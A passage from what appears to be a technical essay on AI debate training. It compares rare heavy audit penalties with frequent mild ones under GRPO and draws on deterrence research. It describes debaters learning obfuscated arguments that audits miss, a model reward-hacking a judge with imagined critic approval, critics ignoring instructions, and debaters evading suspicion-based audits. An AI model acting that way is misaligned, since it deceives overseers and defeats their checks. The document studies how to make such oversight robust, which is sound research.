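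In these experiments, a stronger test can reliably identify the cheating, and cheating is caught far more often than it would be under rare audits. The results are good evidence about the arithmetic of GRPO but poor evidence about how debaters would behave.

A forecaster who says 99% when 90% would be accurate is in the same position as an obfuscating debater, gaining a little most of the time and occasionally losing a lot. According to *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation biases GRPO toward overconfidence when outcomes are partly random. *AlphaBet* (2026) compared training with and without the division under two scoring rules that should reward honest probabilities. Under both rules, the model's probabilities became increasingly extreme with the division. Removing it improved the probabilities significantly without a significant loss of accuracy.

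### Leaving out the division

A variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") leaves out the division, so Becker's condition holds again on average, as the table shows. The variant also changes how the algorithm handles length. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens (word fragments) in each response. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) explains that this dilutes the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. A caught argument of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a 1,000-token argument gets, which is a problem for a scheme aimed at long, padded arguments.

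Removing the division does not seem to do much harm in ordinary training. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters on school mathematics and found accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs of Dr. GRPO, against 52.6% for the standard method. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division helps when rewards are noisy and close together, and makes little difference when they are sparse and noise-free. In the number puzzle, Li, Wang and colleagues found that removing it raised the share of correct answers by 4 to 11 percentage points under their preferred audit scheme, although the model generated 18% to 30% more text.

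*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains why a change can count as an improvement under one method but not the other. With rewards of 0 or 1 and large groups, Dr. GRPO increases the model's average success rate, while the standard method increases a transformed version of it that gives extra weight to the easiest and hardest questions. A developer who uses the standard method's division has therefore changed the objective, and a penalty calculated from average rewards no longer matches it.

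Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as *REINFORCE++* (2025) proposes, does not solve the problem if most batches contain no catch. In a batch of 1,024 arguments, for example, 51 might be obfuscated. Assume that honest arguments all receive the same reward, obfuscation adds 1 to it, and audits catch 1% of obfuscated arguments, each of which then receives a penalty of 200. Audits catch nothing in 60% of such batches, and the advantages of the obfuscated arguments then add up to about +223. In a batch with one catch, the penalty makes the standard deviation almost 30 times larger, so the sum is only about −23. On average, training still reinforces obfuscation. If each batch contained dozens of catches, the standard deviation would vary much less between batches and Becker's condition would apply again.

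Another option is to standardise verdicts and penalties separately before adding them. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) does this because a shared standard deviation makes the weight on one goal affect all the others. In the group of 16, giving the audit term a weight of *λ* makes the average advantage √15 × (1 − *pλ*). The weight then acts as the penalty, and it must exceed 1/*p* to make the average advantage negative.

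Both changes bring back the noise that the division suppressed. Wang and colleagues trained without the division in their experiment comparing frequent mild fines with rare heavy ones. The most negative advantage was −1.3 without audits, −7.5 when audits covered 20% of responses, and −28.7 when they covered 2%. A few fined responses therefore dominated the updates, and the researchers attribute part of the poor result for rare audits to this. Yet those audits were not very rare by the standards of Becker's policy. Each step had 512 responses, so even the 2% rate produced about ten audits.

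A penalty can also be too large for training even when it is not rare. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) varied the penalty in a control task where each trajectory had to end within set limits. With a penalty weight of 100, 39.8% of trajectories did so. The share rose to 79.7% at 350 and fell to 49.2% at 1,000. The paper attributes the decline to noisier gradients. It tested each setting only once, so the exact peak is unreliable, but a rational agent would not have complied less when the penalty rose.

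### Clipping and the optimiser

Training code often contains safeguards against extreme values such as a heavy penalty. The simplest is reward clipping, which limits the penalty directly. If the lowest reward the code allows is −*C* and an obfuscated argument that isn't caught earns *Y*, the penalty cannot exceed *Y* + *C*. With *Y* = 1 and *C* = 10, the limit is 11, so the catch rate must exceed 9% to deter a gain of 1, compared with 0.2% in the earlier example.

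Some safeguards weaken the penalty's effect but are harder to notice because the recorded reward still shows it in full. Gradient clipping, for example, shrinks the whole update when it exceeds a set length. Suppose 49 steps out of 50 each push towards obfuscation with a strength of 0.5, and the remaining step, which contains a catch, pushes towards honesty with a strength of 50. Without clipping, the net push is 25.5 towards honesty. If clipping limits every update to 1, the limit used in both of the audit experiments just described, the net push is 23.5 towards obfuscation.

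Many algorithms also limit how far repeated updates on the same batch can change the probability of a response. With a common setting, a caught argument stops affecting these updates once its probability has fallen by 20%, so the rest of the penalty has no effect. Methods designed to resist corrupted rewards create a similar limit. Li, Tian and colleagues pass rewards through a function that levels off for extreme values, which protects training from faulty scores but also weakens severe penalties that are deliberate.

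The optimiser turns gradients into parameter changes. Adam, a common optimiser, divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of recent squared gradients. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) showed that Adam can fail to reach the best solution even in a simple problem, because older gradients fade from this average. *Adaptive Gradient Methods with Dynamic Bound of Learning Rate* (2019) gives an example in which a correct gradient of size 2 cannot undo a wrong gradient of size 1, because Adam scales the larger one down more.

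The same thing can happen with rare catches. Suppose a single parameter controls obfuscation. In every 1,000 steps, the gradient pushes towards obfuscation with a strength of 1 for 999 steps, then a catch pushes back with a strength of 2,000. The total push towards honesty is about twice the total push towards obfuscation. The example assumes that Adam's running average has a memory of about 100 steps, as in the programming experiment, and ignores Adam's momentum, which blends successive gradients.

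When the model is caught, Adam's average of squared gradients jumps to about 40,000, so Adam divides the gradient by 200 and moves the parameter 10 units towards honesty. The average then decays, and the other 999 steps move the parameter about 139 units towards obfuscation. If the average has a memory of about 1,000 steps, the parameter moves about 25 units towards honesty and 16 towards obfuscation, a net movement of about 9 units towards honesty.

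Adam's memory therefore has to be long compared with the time between catches. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) shows that whether Adam converges depends on its settings, and that for a wide range of fixed settings there is some problem on which it reaches the wrong answer. A developer could lengthen the memory, but would need to know in advance how rare catches will be.

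### When obfuscation becomes rare and catches stop

Suppose the scheme overcomes these problems and reduces obfuscation from 5% to 0.1%. With the same 0.2% catch rate, 100,000 debates would then contain an average of 100 obfuscated arguments, and audits would catch an average of 0.2 of them. The chance of catching none is 82%. Collecting the 16 catches needed at *k* = 2 would take eight million debates instead of 160,000.

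Each time an obfuscated argument escapes the audit, the reward trains the debater to obfuscate more, whereas a rational debater would remember that the penalty makes obfuscation a losing strategy. On average, 500 obfuscated arguments pass through training for each one caught, and about one in twenty gaps between catches is longer than 1,500 arguments. If the learning rate is high enough for a few hundred rewarded examples to change the model noticeably, obfuscation can become common again before the next penalty.

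Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse, because the rarer obfuscation becomes, the more strongly training reinforces each obfuscated argument that escapes. Under the earlier assumptions, each such argument gets an advantage of +1 when there are eight in a group of 16, and +3.87 when there is only one.

Training removes the last bad responses slowly, even when the reward signal is right on average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO with a verifier that sometimes rewards wrong answers. In this model, the probability of a bad response shrinks if the verifier accepts correct answers more often than incorrect ones, and grows if the reverse is true. When that probability is near zero and rewards are still noisy, it falls at a rate roughly proportional to its square, so going from 1% to 0.5% takes about ten times as long as going from 10% to 5%.

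*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested this kind of prediction on programming tasks with imperfect tests. As the theory predicts, the share of wrongly rewarded answers did not grow in any of three model families. But it fell in only one family and stayed level in the other two, even when training ran twice as long.

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) found that agents that had learned to avoid catastrophic states tended to return to them periodically, even in toy problems. Once an agent behaves well, its recent experience no longer includes catastrophes, and further training can overwrite what it learned about them. To address this, they trained a second model to predict when a catastrophe was near, and penalized the agent for approaching one as well as for reaching it. Their agents learned by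 estimating the value of actions, not by policy gradients, but a debater that no longer produces obfuscated arguments also has no recent experience of being penalized for them.

In one of their programming runs, Li, Wang and colleagues audited only 10% of accepted responses, starting with the groups where the fewest responses had passed, and gave each exposed cheat a reward of −11.5. Cheating fell from about a quarter of responses to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20, then rose to 10.2% by steps 36 to 40. When they continued training with a fresh optimiser, it reached 44.9% within ten steps. The expected penalty, averaged over all accepted responses, was only half the gain from cheating, so the run as a whole did not meet Becker's condition. The lack of catches is therefore not the only possible explanation for the relapse. Runs of 40 steps also cannot show whether a scheme that meets the condition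 would stay effective for longer.

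## Choosing between rare severe penalties and frequent mild ones

A developer can keep the expected penalty constant while changing how often it is imposed. Suppose obfuscation gains the debater 1 and an audit finds a flaw half the time. Auditing 1% of arguments with a penalty of 300 and auditing 30% with a penalty of 10 both impose an average penalty of 1.5 per obfuscated argument. A rational debater would treat these schemes alike, although the milder one needs thirty times as many audits. Wang and colleagues' small chat models improved more under frequent mild fines, so the choice may matter a good deal for a model in training. Researchers have spent much longer studying how people, who also learn from experience, respond to rare losses.

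### Losses that people learn about by trial

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Israel choices between gambles. Half the students read the odds. The others saw two buttons on a screen, pressed each as often as they liked to see what it paid, and then picked one for a real payoff. In one problem, they could take a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32, which is a slightly larger loss on average. The certain loss was the choice of 64% of the 25 students who read the odds, compared with 28% of the 25 who sampled.

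A debater in training also has to sample. Obfuscation resembles the gamble, and honest play resembles the certain loss because the debater gives up the gain from obfuscation every time.

The difference arose partly because students stopped sampling early, typically after about 15 presses in total. Someone who presses a button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing a loss that occurs 10% of the time, and a 93% chance of never seeing one that occurs 1% of the time. All 12 students who saw the 32-point loss less often than its odds implied chose the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent draws also influenced choices more than earlier ones. Across all the problems, the second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted 59%.

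Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that sampling error might fully explain why people underweight rare events when they learn from experience. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) examines this objection. Sampling error would also affect neural networks, since any learner that draws few samples will miss rare losses. A tendency to discount rare losses already experienced may not carry over from people to networks. Plain policy-gradient training doesn't discount them, because a penalty of 300 enters the update at full size, but dividing by the standard deviation does. The students also chose once after a handful of draws, whereas a training run can continue until the averages become clear, if the developer can afford it.

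### Punishing violations early

*Continuous punishment and the potential of gentle rule enforcement* (Erev, Ingram and colleagues, 2010) compared two ways of using a limited number of punishments. Eighty students played in groups of four for 200 rounds. In each round, every student pressed one of two unmarked buttons. One always paid 1 point. The other paid 3 points, or nothing if the experimenters punished the choice. Nobody told the students that there was a rule, so they had to learn from their payoffs, as a debater does if the audit rule is not in its prompt.

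In half the groups, the experimenters punished one violator per round. In the rest, they punished every violation, up to a limit of 200 punishments. Students broke the rule in 67% of choices when punishment was spread evenly and in 8% when it came early. The early scheme also used far fewer punishments, about 56 per group against more than 190, because students stopped breaking the rule long before the experimenters reached the limit.

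Before running the experiment, Erev and colleagues simulated learners under different detection probabilities. They raised the fine as detection became less likely, so that the expected fine for a violation was always 3 points, compared with the 2 points gained by breaking the rule.

| Detection probability | Fine | Violations, early punishment | Violations, even punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 54% | 60% |
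| 30% | 10 | 29% | 62% |
| 70% | 4.3 | 16% | 77% |
| 90% | 3.3 | 11% | 80% |

With early punishment, frequent mild fines were far more effective than rare heavy ones. With even punishment, rare heavy fines were more effective, probably because the enforcer could fine only one violator per round. When detection is likely, the enforcer catches several violators in the same round, and most of them escape the fine. Frequent mild fines therefore work only if the enforcer can impose all of them.

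Erev and colleagues ran a field test during final exams in seven university courses, each held in two rooms. In one room, chosen at random, proctors drew up the seating map 50 minutes into the exam instead of at the start, which left them free to give mild warnings early. In all seven courses, students in that room reported less cheating than students in the other room. But these reports were only the students' impressions, and the researchers did not measure whether the proctors gave more warnings.

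The comparison with debate fails mainly because the laboratory experimenters saw every violation without effort but had a limited supply of punishments, while a developer training debaters can impose unlimited penalties but has to work hard to find flaws. To copy the early scheme exactly, the developer would have to audit every argument until it had caught 200 flaws. If the debater became honest after 56 catches, the developer would never reach 200 and would have to keep auditing every argument.

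The same difference rules out deciding punishments by lottery, which would otherwise be attractive. *Frequent probabilistic punishment in law enforcement* (Perry, Erev and Haruvy, 2002) proposes telling offenders immediately that they have been caught, then holding a lottery to decide the punishment. This saves on punishments, but a developer who has already found a flaw saves nothing by letting the debater off.

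### Certainty and severity outside the laboratory

Nagin's *Deterrence* reviews the evidence from criminology and concludes that the chance of getting caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary for policymakers, reaches the same conclusion from his earlier work.

Nagin singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing:

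- In a randomised trial, people with unpaid court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced an imminent threat of jail, even for a short time.
- In California, people with two convictions that counted towards the "three strikes" law had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one. Their next serious conviction could bring 25 years or more.
- Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect.
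- In Florida, offending did not fall noticeably at 18, the age at which punishments become much harsher.
- A national survey found that young men thought jail for car theft more likely once they reached the age of majority, by about 5 percentage points, but found no convincing change in their behaviour.

Nagin infers that severity has diminishing returns: a short sentence deters far more than no sentence, but adding years to a long one deters little more. Studies of policing, however, consistently find that more officers on the street reduce crime. For example, crime in the centre of Washington fell when terrorism alerts brought more police there.

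None of these studies compares a rare heavy punishment with a frequent light one of the same average size, so they do not directly test Becker's arithmetic. Some of the likely reasons for the pattern also apply only to people. Someone who is arrested can lose their job or their family's respect whatever the sentence, and Nagin suggests that these informal losses help explain why certainty matters more. A debater has no job or family to lose, and a penalty of 300 takes full effect at once, unlike a twenty-year sentence. But diminishing returns have a close counterpart in training when clipping or standardisation keeps a larger penalty from producing a larger update.

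Police patrols are also a poor model for finding hidden flaws, because an obfuscated argument is more like fraud than street robbery. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in 1944, street robbery rose sharply, but fraud changed less.

Tax evasion is a better comparison. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Evasion was close to zero on income that employers and banks also reported, but substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more of this self-reported income, and letters that stated a higher chance of audit had a larger effect.

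The experiment varied the chance of an audit but not the fine, so it cannot show how the two trade off. Its results also depended on taxpayers' beliefs, since someone who has just been audited may expect another audit, and someone who receives a letter can act on it before any audit happens. A debater, by contrast, learns nothing from passing an audit.

The result for independently reported income applies better to debate. An employer's report makes a false declaration easy to catch without an audit. A developer can get some of the same benefit by making debaters state claims in a form software can check, such as calculations it can rerun or quotations it can look up.

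### Rare checks on evaluators

In theory, rare checks are enough to get paid evaluators to judge work carefully, and their task is close to AI oversight. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) uses the example of students who grade one another's essays. Careful grading takes effort, so a student may prefer to glance at an essay and guess.

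Under their simplest rule, a teaching assistant regrades an essay with probability *p* and the student's reward depends on how well the two grades agree. Otherwise the student gets a fixed reward. Suppose careful grading costs the student effort worth 0.1, a careful grade matches the assistant's 80% of the time, a guess matches 50% of the time, and a match earns *R*. Careful grading pays when

0.8*pR* − 0.1 > 0.5*pR*,

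so *p* must exceed 1 ÷ (3*R*). With a reward of 1 the assistant has to check a third of the essays, and with a reward of 10 only about 3.3%. As in Becker's model, a larger stake makes up for fewer checks. Grades and points cost the teacher nothing, and no student needs to consider what the others will do.

The main alternative rewards students for agreeing with one another. Gao and colleagues show that students can then coordinate on something easy to observe, such as an essay's length, and all earn the reward without reading the essay. Adding checks can remove the incentive to coordinate, but for every scheme of this type that they examined, this took at least as many checks as the simple rule requires.

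The result is useful to a developer who uses cheap AI auditors and can afford only a few expert reviews. Rewarding the auditors for agreeing with each other would encourage them to agree on superficial features. Comparing a few randomly chosen reports with an expert's gives them a better incentive, provided that the expert can tell careful work from guesswork.

Because of that proviso, the result also has little bearing on obfuscation. A teaching assistant who reads an essay can usually judge its quality, but an auditor may read an entire obfuscated argument without finding the flaw. The theory also assumes that students care only about average reward and respond to the rule as stated. But an AI auditor that learned by policy gradients would have the same difficulty with rare, large rewards as a debater has with rare, large penalties.

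### Charging every argument a predicted penalty

A developer who can audit only rarely may still be able to penalize often. One way is to audit a random sample of arguments, train a model to predict how likely an argument is to fail an audit, and penalize every argument in proportion to that probability. If the predicted probability is *q*, the penalty is *K* × *q*, where *K* sets the scale.

The charge deters obfuscation if

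*K* × (*q* for an obfuscated argument − *q* for an honest one) > *g*.

With a gain of 1 and predictions of 20% and 2%, *K* must exceed about 5.6. At *K* = 6, the debater loses 1.2 for an obfuscated argument and 0.12 for an honest one. These penalties are on the same scale as the verdict. They also apply to every obfuscated argument, so dividing by the standard deviation no longer makes most updates favour obfuscation.

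Collecting enough examples takes the most effort. Suppose 5% of arguments are obfuscated and audits find half the flaws. Then 2,000 random audits will detect flaws in about 50 obfuscated arguments and miss them in about 50 others, which the predictor will learn to treat as sound.

The predictor may also fail to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones, since Barnes and Christiano's judges could not. It would then give every argument the same 2.5% chance of failure and the same penalty. Subtracting the baseline removes a constant penalty, so the debater would face no deterrent, however large *K* was.

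A predictor that starts out accurate may become less so as the debater trains against it for thousands of steps, because the debater gets a higher reward for any obfuscated argument that the predictor rates as sound. Wang and colleagues' chat models learned to exploit an automatic scorer in this way. The developer therefore has to keep running random audits and retrain the predictor on the debater's latest arguments.

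Random audits can also correct the charge directly. Suppose the audit probability is *a*. When an audit takes place, the developer adds

(*K* ÷ *a*) × (*result* − *q*)

to the usual charge, where *result* is 1 if the audit finds a flaw and 0 if it doesn't. The average charge is then *K* times the true chance that an audit would find a flaw, even if the predictor is wrong.

This correction brings back the rare, heavy penalties. With *K* = 3, *a* = 2% and a predicted chance of 50%, an audit that finds a flaw raises the charge from 1.5 to 76.5, and one that finds nothing turns it into a reward of 73.5. Even if the prediction is exactly right, the standard deviation of the charge is about 10.6, compared with 14.9 for audits alone, so the predictor removes less than a third of the noise. A developer who leaves out the correction gets much smoother training, but has to trust the predictor.

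The developer could judge whether the predictor is worth having by estimating what audit rate would deter the debater equally well. This adapts an idea from *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024), which measures ways of paying evaluators by how much checking they would replace. A predictor that deters as well as auditing 20% of arguments would be valuable, but one that only matches a 2% audit rate probably isn't worth the risk that the debater will learn to fool it.

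### Auditing suspicious arguments more often

A flaw predictor is safer as a guide to where to look. The developer gives each argument its own audit probability, higher for suspicious arguments, and divides the penalty by that probability. An argument with audit probability *a* loses *K* ÷ *a* if the audit finds a flaw, so the expected penalty is

*a* × *d* × (*K* ÷ *a*) = *d* × *K*.

The audit probability cancels out, and obfuscation is unprofitable on average whenever *d* × *K* exceeds *g*.

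In the next table, 50 of 1,000 arguments are obfuscated. A predictor flags 100 arguments, including 40 of the obfuscated ones. Audits find half the flaws, and *K* is 3.

| Arguments | Audit probability | Penalty | Number of audits | Average number of catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, at a uniform rate | 5% | 60 | 50 | 1.25 |
| The 100 flagged | 32% | 9.4 | 32 | 6.4 |
| The 900 not flagged | 2% | 150 | 18 | 0.1 |

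Both schemes use 50 audits and give every obfuscated argument an expected penalty of 1.5, but the weighted scheme catches about five times as many flaws, nearly all of which receive a mild penalty. It audits honest arguments that look suspicious more often than other honest arguments, but a mistaken finding against them carries a smaller penalty. If the false-alarm rate is the same for both groups, their average penalty is therefore no higher.

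Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, prove that varying the rate of checks saves work in peer grading. In one example with three students grading each assignment, the teaching assistant must regrade half the assignments under a fixed rate, but only 18% when the chance of a check depends on the grade a student reports. In their model, a student earns a reward only when a check confirms the grade, so a check can benefit a student as well as hurt one. The rule checks the less common grade more often, because otherwise students could do well by always reporting the common one. The example supports varying the rate, but not specifically checking whatever looks suspicious.

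Zarkoob and colleagues also warn that variable rates create new ways to manipulate the system. The obvious one for a debater is to avoid looking suspicious. If the debater learned to keep all 50 obfuscated arguments in the table from being flagged, audits would catch 0.5 of them on average, fewer than with a uniform rate. The expected penalty would still be correct, but penalties would again be rare and heavy.

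Experience with police patrols is more encouraging. In Minneapolis, 3% of addresses and intersections produced half of all calls to the police, and doubling patrols at such places reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%. A review of nine evaluations of this approach, which Nagin summarises, found no evidence that much crime moved to nearby streets. But a debater can change its style more easily than a drug market can move, and each obfuscated argument that goes undetected makes the debater more likely to use that style again.

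The scheme therefore needs a minimum audit probability for every argument. A cap on the penalty sets this minimum. If the training code allows no penalty above 100 and *K* is 3, the audit probability must be at least 3%. The code should also record the probability it used for each draw, because dividing by the wrong probability changes the expected penalty. If the audit of a flagged argument exposes a flaw in one that the lottery did not select, the developer should record the flaw but not penalise it, because a penalty would make the true chance of punishment higher than the recorded one.

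For most developers, the weighted scheme is a better first choice than applying a predicted penalty to every argument. A bad predictor wastes audits, but it does not let debaters gain from obfuscation on average.

### Auditing heavily at first

The developer can also concentrate audits at the start of training. Suppose a run has 100,000 debates and a budget of 2,000 audits. At first, 5% of arguments are obfuscated, and an audit of one has a 50% chance of detecting the flaw. A uniform 2% audit rate catches 2.5 flaws on average in the first 5,000 debates. Auditing 20% of those debates catches about 25 and leaves 1,000 audits for the rest of the run, a rate of about 1%. With *K* = 3, the penalty is 15 in the early phase and about 285 afterwards.

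Early audits find more flaws because obfuscation is still common, and they can discourage it before thousands of unpunished examples reinforce it. A trained debater can't wait for audits to become less frequent, as a rational one would if the later penalty were too small, because it has no information about later audits unless someone provides it. If early training makes obfuscation rare enough, the debater may never produce another example of it to learn from.

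However, "rare enough" is a strict requirement. If early audits reduce obfuscation to one argument in a million, the remaining 95,000 debates will probably contain none. But if the rate falls only to one in a thousand, there would be about 95 obfuscated arguments in those debates at that initial rate, and nearly all of them would escape and earn the full gain.

Heavy early auditing may also come at the wrong time. An inexperienced debater may write clumsy false arguments that any judge can reject, and learn to obfuscate only once it is skilled. Auditing heavily in the first 5,000 debates would then use up half the budget before the problem appeared. In Erev and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, students could break the rule from the first round, and the remaining punishments were still available if they broke it later.

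A developer should therefore reduce audits in response to measurements, not on a fixed schedule. The detection probability is estimated from test debates in which the debater must defend a wrong answer, and these also show whether it can obfuscate. Deep audits of a separate random sample show whether it does so when it has a choice. If the debater has become able to obfuscate since the last measurement, the audit rate should go back up even if no audit has yet found a flaw.

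### Stating the odds in the prompt

The easiest option is to state the audit rule in the debater's prompt, for example that a random 2% of arguments will be audited and that a hidden flaw will bring a penalty of 150. A model that can reason about the rule might then avoid obfuscation without first being caught. Evidence from people gives some support for this. In the gambling experiment, students who read the odds avoided the rare, large loss far more often than those who learned them by sampling, and Danish taxpayers responded to a letter.

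Experience can undo this effect. In later experiments that gave people both a description and repeated feedback, they at first preferred a certain loss of 1 to a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, but this preference reversed after fewer than five rounds. A debater gets feedback over thousands of rounds. If 99% of its obfuscated arguments go unpenalized, most updates reinforce ignoring the warning.

Before any training, the developer can check how a model responds to different stated rules by giving it the same questions under each, such as a 1% audit rate with a penalty of 300 and a 30% rate with a penalty of 10. If an audit is equally likely to detect obfuscation under both rules, a rational debater would behave identically under both. If the model obfuscates more under the 1% rule, stating the odds has not removed the disadvantage of rare audits. If it obfuscates equally under both rules and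 under no rule at all, it is probably ignoring the stated rules.

Overstating the audit rate is a poor solution. Telling the debater that half of all arguments will be audited when the true rate is 1% may work at first, but the rewards will reflect the true rate. Varying the true rate and stating it correctly in each prompt would give the debater useful information. But if some of the stated rates are too low to deter obfuscation, the debater will learn to obfuscate when it sees them.

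Even an accurate statement could teach the debater to be honest only when the prompt mentions audits. The developer can guard against this by leaving the statement out of a random half of the prompts and auditing both halves at the same rate. Obfuscation then lowers the debater's average reward by the same amount with or without the statement. If the debater still obfuscates more when the statement is missing, the statement is deterring obfuscation that the penalties alone do not deter.

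## What training experiments with debaters have shown

No experiment that trained debaters has yet tested rare audits with severe penalties. These experiments do show how closely trained debaters follow the incentives that a debate game creates in theory.

Earlier work is of limited use here because the debaters could not choose what to argue. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate questions about short stories the judge could not read. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. A debater assigned the wrong answer has no honest way to win, so this design cannot show whether an incentive makes a debater honest. In two 2026 experiments on mathematics, the proposer chooses its own answer.

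### A game that small models barely learned

Prover-estimator debate, the main rival to audits as a remedy for obfuscation, favours honest play in theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play it. Each debate was about one possible answer to a multiple-choice question on a passage, often several thousand words long. The prover (the proposer) broke the claim that this answer was correct into subclaims, and the estimator (the critic) assigned them probabilities. A stronger commercial model stood in for the human judge. It ran several checks on the last claim and ruled by majority vote.

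The prover and estimator started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. After every round of debates, training moved the estimator's probabilities towards the stronger model's rulings. The prover trained with GRPO after every fifth round. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, while the prover remained almost identical to the original model and earned a negative reward on average. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they should have supported, and all the estimator's probabilities were close to 50%.

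Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural rather than a result of model size or the details of the set-up. They argue that a game can reward honesty at its equilibrium without providing a gradient toward that equilibrium. The same worry applies to rare audits, so their conclusion would be important if correct, but their evidence for it is weak.

The prover had very little training. With at most 100 rounds for the smallest model and an update every fifth round, it received about 20 updates. The training objective also penalised it for moving away from the original model, so it could have stayed almost unchanged under nearly any reward. In addition, the theory guarantees honest play only against a strong estimator, and 60% accuracy is not strong. According to the abstract, the models settled into strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with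 a prover that barely changed.

Guan and Hou acknowledge most of these limits. They used small models and shallow debates, did not reward the prover for sensible subclaims, and had no measure of obfuscation. They recommend first checking the stronger model's rulings, then training the estimator alone until it is accurate, and then training both together. That plan makes sense only if better training might close the gap, so it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the gap is structural.

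The experiment is more convincing as a warning about unreliable rulings. Suppose an auditor is right 60% of the time on both flawed and sound arguments. It condemns 60% of the flawed arguments it checks and 40% of the sound ones, so giving up obfuscation reduces a debater's expected penalty per audit by only a fifth of the full penalty. If the audit probability is 1% and the gain from obfuscation is 1, the penalty must exceed 500 to deter it. If the auditor still caught 60% of flawed arguments but never condemned a sound one, a penalty of about 167 would be enough.

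Guan and Hou also found a fault in their scoring that could easily occur in audit code. In a comparison without training, a few debates appeared to have perfectly accurate probabilities because the estimator had failed to give a valid probability. If audit code records a failed audit as a clean one, a debater escapes the penalty whenever its argument confuses the auditor into producing an unreadable report. The code should repeat failed audits and count the failures.

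### Competition mathematics with a stronger model

Kenton and colleagues trained a far more capable model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. They compared debate with two kinds of training that had no critic. In one, the judge read only the solution, and in the other, the reward came from the answer key.

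| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while reward rises |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on true answers, a gain of only about two percentage points. The comparison used four runs with debate, three with the judge alone and one with true answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate reaches the higher peak, but warn that this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

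They consider the difference after the peak more important, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop. When the judge read only the solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a form of reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the task better). By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's solutions contained remarks that imitated the judge or an imaginary critic. The judge's own reports shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

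In one of the published examples, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile one at a time, and a secretary types from the top. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. The model's solution had the secretary always typing letter 9 first after lunch, which gave 128 orders. The model padded this solution with approving comments from an imaginary critic and judge, and the real judge accepted it. The correct count is 704, because letter 9 may also arrive later in the afternoon or have been typed before lunch.

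A competent opponent could explain that mistake in one sentence. In debate training, the proposer did not develop the same tricks, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. In one debate, the critic correctly pointed out that the proposer's minimum occurred at a value the variables could not reach. This is good evidence that debate discourages mistakes a critic can find, but little evidence about obfuscated arguments, whose flaws the critic cannot find. The judge ruled only on the final answer, and the researchers measured accuracy the same way, so a correct answer with faulty reasoning counted as a success.

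Differences in training make the table's comparison over time harder to interpret. Debate used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. Slower training alone could have delayed the reward hacking. A test with a weakened judge gives better evidence that the debate itself helped. The researchers turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its reports to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts stayed accurate for longer with a critique than without one, and longer still when the proposer could reply.

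### Rewards override instructions

By default, Kenton and colleagues prompted the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Prompting it instead to make the strongest possible case against the solution led to the same behaviour.

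The same thing happened in the other direction. In one experiment, the proposer had instructions to give a convincing wrong answer. At first it obeyed, and its accuracy was very low. With training it came to ignore the instructions, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as with the normal prompt. However, a critic instructed to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training. The judge believed the critic, so the rewards did not discourage this behavior.

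Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because a model that has learned to mislead through training may be harder to correct than one prompted to do so. But the test does show that rewards can override a prompt. They might also override a stated audit rule if most obfuscated arguments went unpunished.

An auditor who samples steps at random needs an argument with distinct steps. In one unsuccessful experiment, Kenton and colleagues required a model without a critic to write numbered steps, each with a character limit. Its accuracy peaked lower than with free-form solutions and then fell quickly. They suspect the format took up capacity the model needed for the mathematics. A developer could instead let the proposer write freely and have another model divide the finished argument into steps for the auditor.

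### Critics that fool the judge

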